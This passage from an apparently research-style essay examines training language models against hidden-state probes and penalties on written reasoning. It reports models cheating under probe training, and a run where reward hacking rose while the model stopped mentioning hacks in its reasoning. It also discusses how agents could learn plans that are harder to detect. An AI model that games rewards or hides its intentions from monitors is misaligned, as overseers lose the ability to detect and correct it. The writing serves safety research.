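Zhou and Tao also trained three models against a probe on hidden states, and all three cheated in at least 95% of answers. This was not a fair test of the probe, because they read it at a different position in training than in validation. They had validated it at the end of the program, where its AUROC was 0.775, but during training they read it after an added question about truthfulness. Its score at that position was about 0.000000001 from the first recorded step, which gave the models almost nothing to learn from. A developer could catch this mistake by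 checking, before training starts, that the scores differ between honest and cheating runs.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Written reasoning is another kind of readout, and penalising it can have similar effects. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the main results. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

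If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of which were silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of which were silent. An overseer who counted only the hacks that the model discussed would have seen a fall from 89 to 80 and concluded that hacking had declined slightly.

In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the model stopped mentioning them in the other run because its reasoning was penalised. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

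Refitting a text monitor may help less than refitting a probe on hidden states, because a new monitor cannot recover a thought that the model has stopped writing down. A new probe might still find that thought if the network needs it to choose an action.

### Penalising an expected outcome

These experiments were about harmful answers, honesty, cheating and written reasoning. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* lists earlier probe-training studies, which targeted toxicity, sycophancy, deception, hallucinations and reward hacking. None of these experiments or earlier studies trained a model on what it expected its own actions to cause.

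Such an estimate may be harder to distort, because an agent needs to know what its actions will do in order to plan. If a coding agent stops expecting careless edits to break the program, it will make more of them and earn less reward, so training on the task pushes the estimate back towards the truth. The plans in the Sokoban networks should have this protection, since editing them changed what the agent did.

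But planning depends mainly on how the options compare. Suppose an agent puts the chance of breakage at 0.6 for one edit and 0.3 for another. If training lowers both estimates by 0.2, the agent still prefers the safer edit, but an alarm set at 0.5 no longer goes off for the riskier one. The frozen harmfulness probes failed because of a similar shift. The need to plan therefore does more to preserve the order of the estimates than their absolute values. A network could also keep an accurate estimate for its own use and a distorted copy where the probe reads.

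The protection disappears when an outcome, such as an unnoticed password leak, doesn't affect the agent's reward, because nothing in the task would then correct a distorted estimate.

Expected detection is a different case, because an agent that wants to avoid being caught needs to predict detection accurately. Penalising the agent whenever it expects to be caught could leave the probe working but teach the agent to choose plans that are harder to detect, which would make it more dangerous. A penalty on expected harm would be safer, because the agent could not satisfy it by hiding the harm better.

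Refitting also requires labels. For side effects, a developer can get them by rerunning the tests after each run, but could then penalise broken tests directly, without a probe. A probe would add most where the outcome is hidden or arrives late, which is also where refitting is hardest. If the probe is accurate enough, a possible compromise is to label a small share of runs carefully and use the probe for the rest, as Cundy and Gleave did.

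Early failure probes for coding agents are far from accurate enough to train on. GRPO learns by comparing attempts at the same task, and the probes that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested did little better than chance at predicting which of those attempts would fail, so training on their scores would add little but noise.

A developer can also use a readout without training the model on it, by having the agent propose several plans and carry out the one with the lowest predicted harm. Girstl and colleagues' constrained agent chose between actions in a similar way. Choosing between plans still favours those whose harm the probe fails to detect, but the model does not learn to produce more of these plans because its weights do not change.
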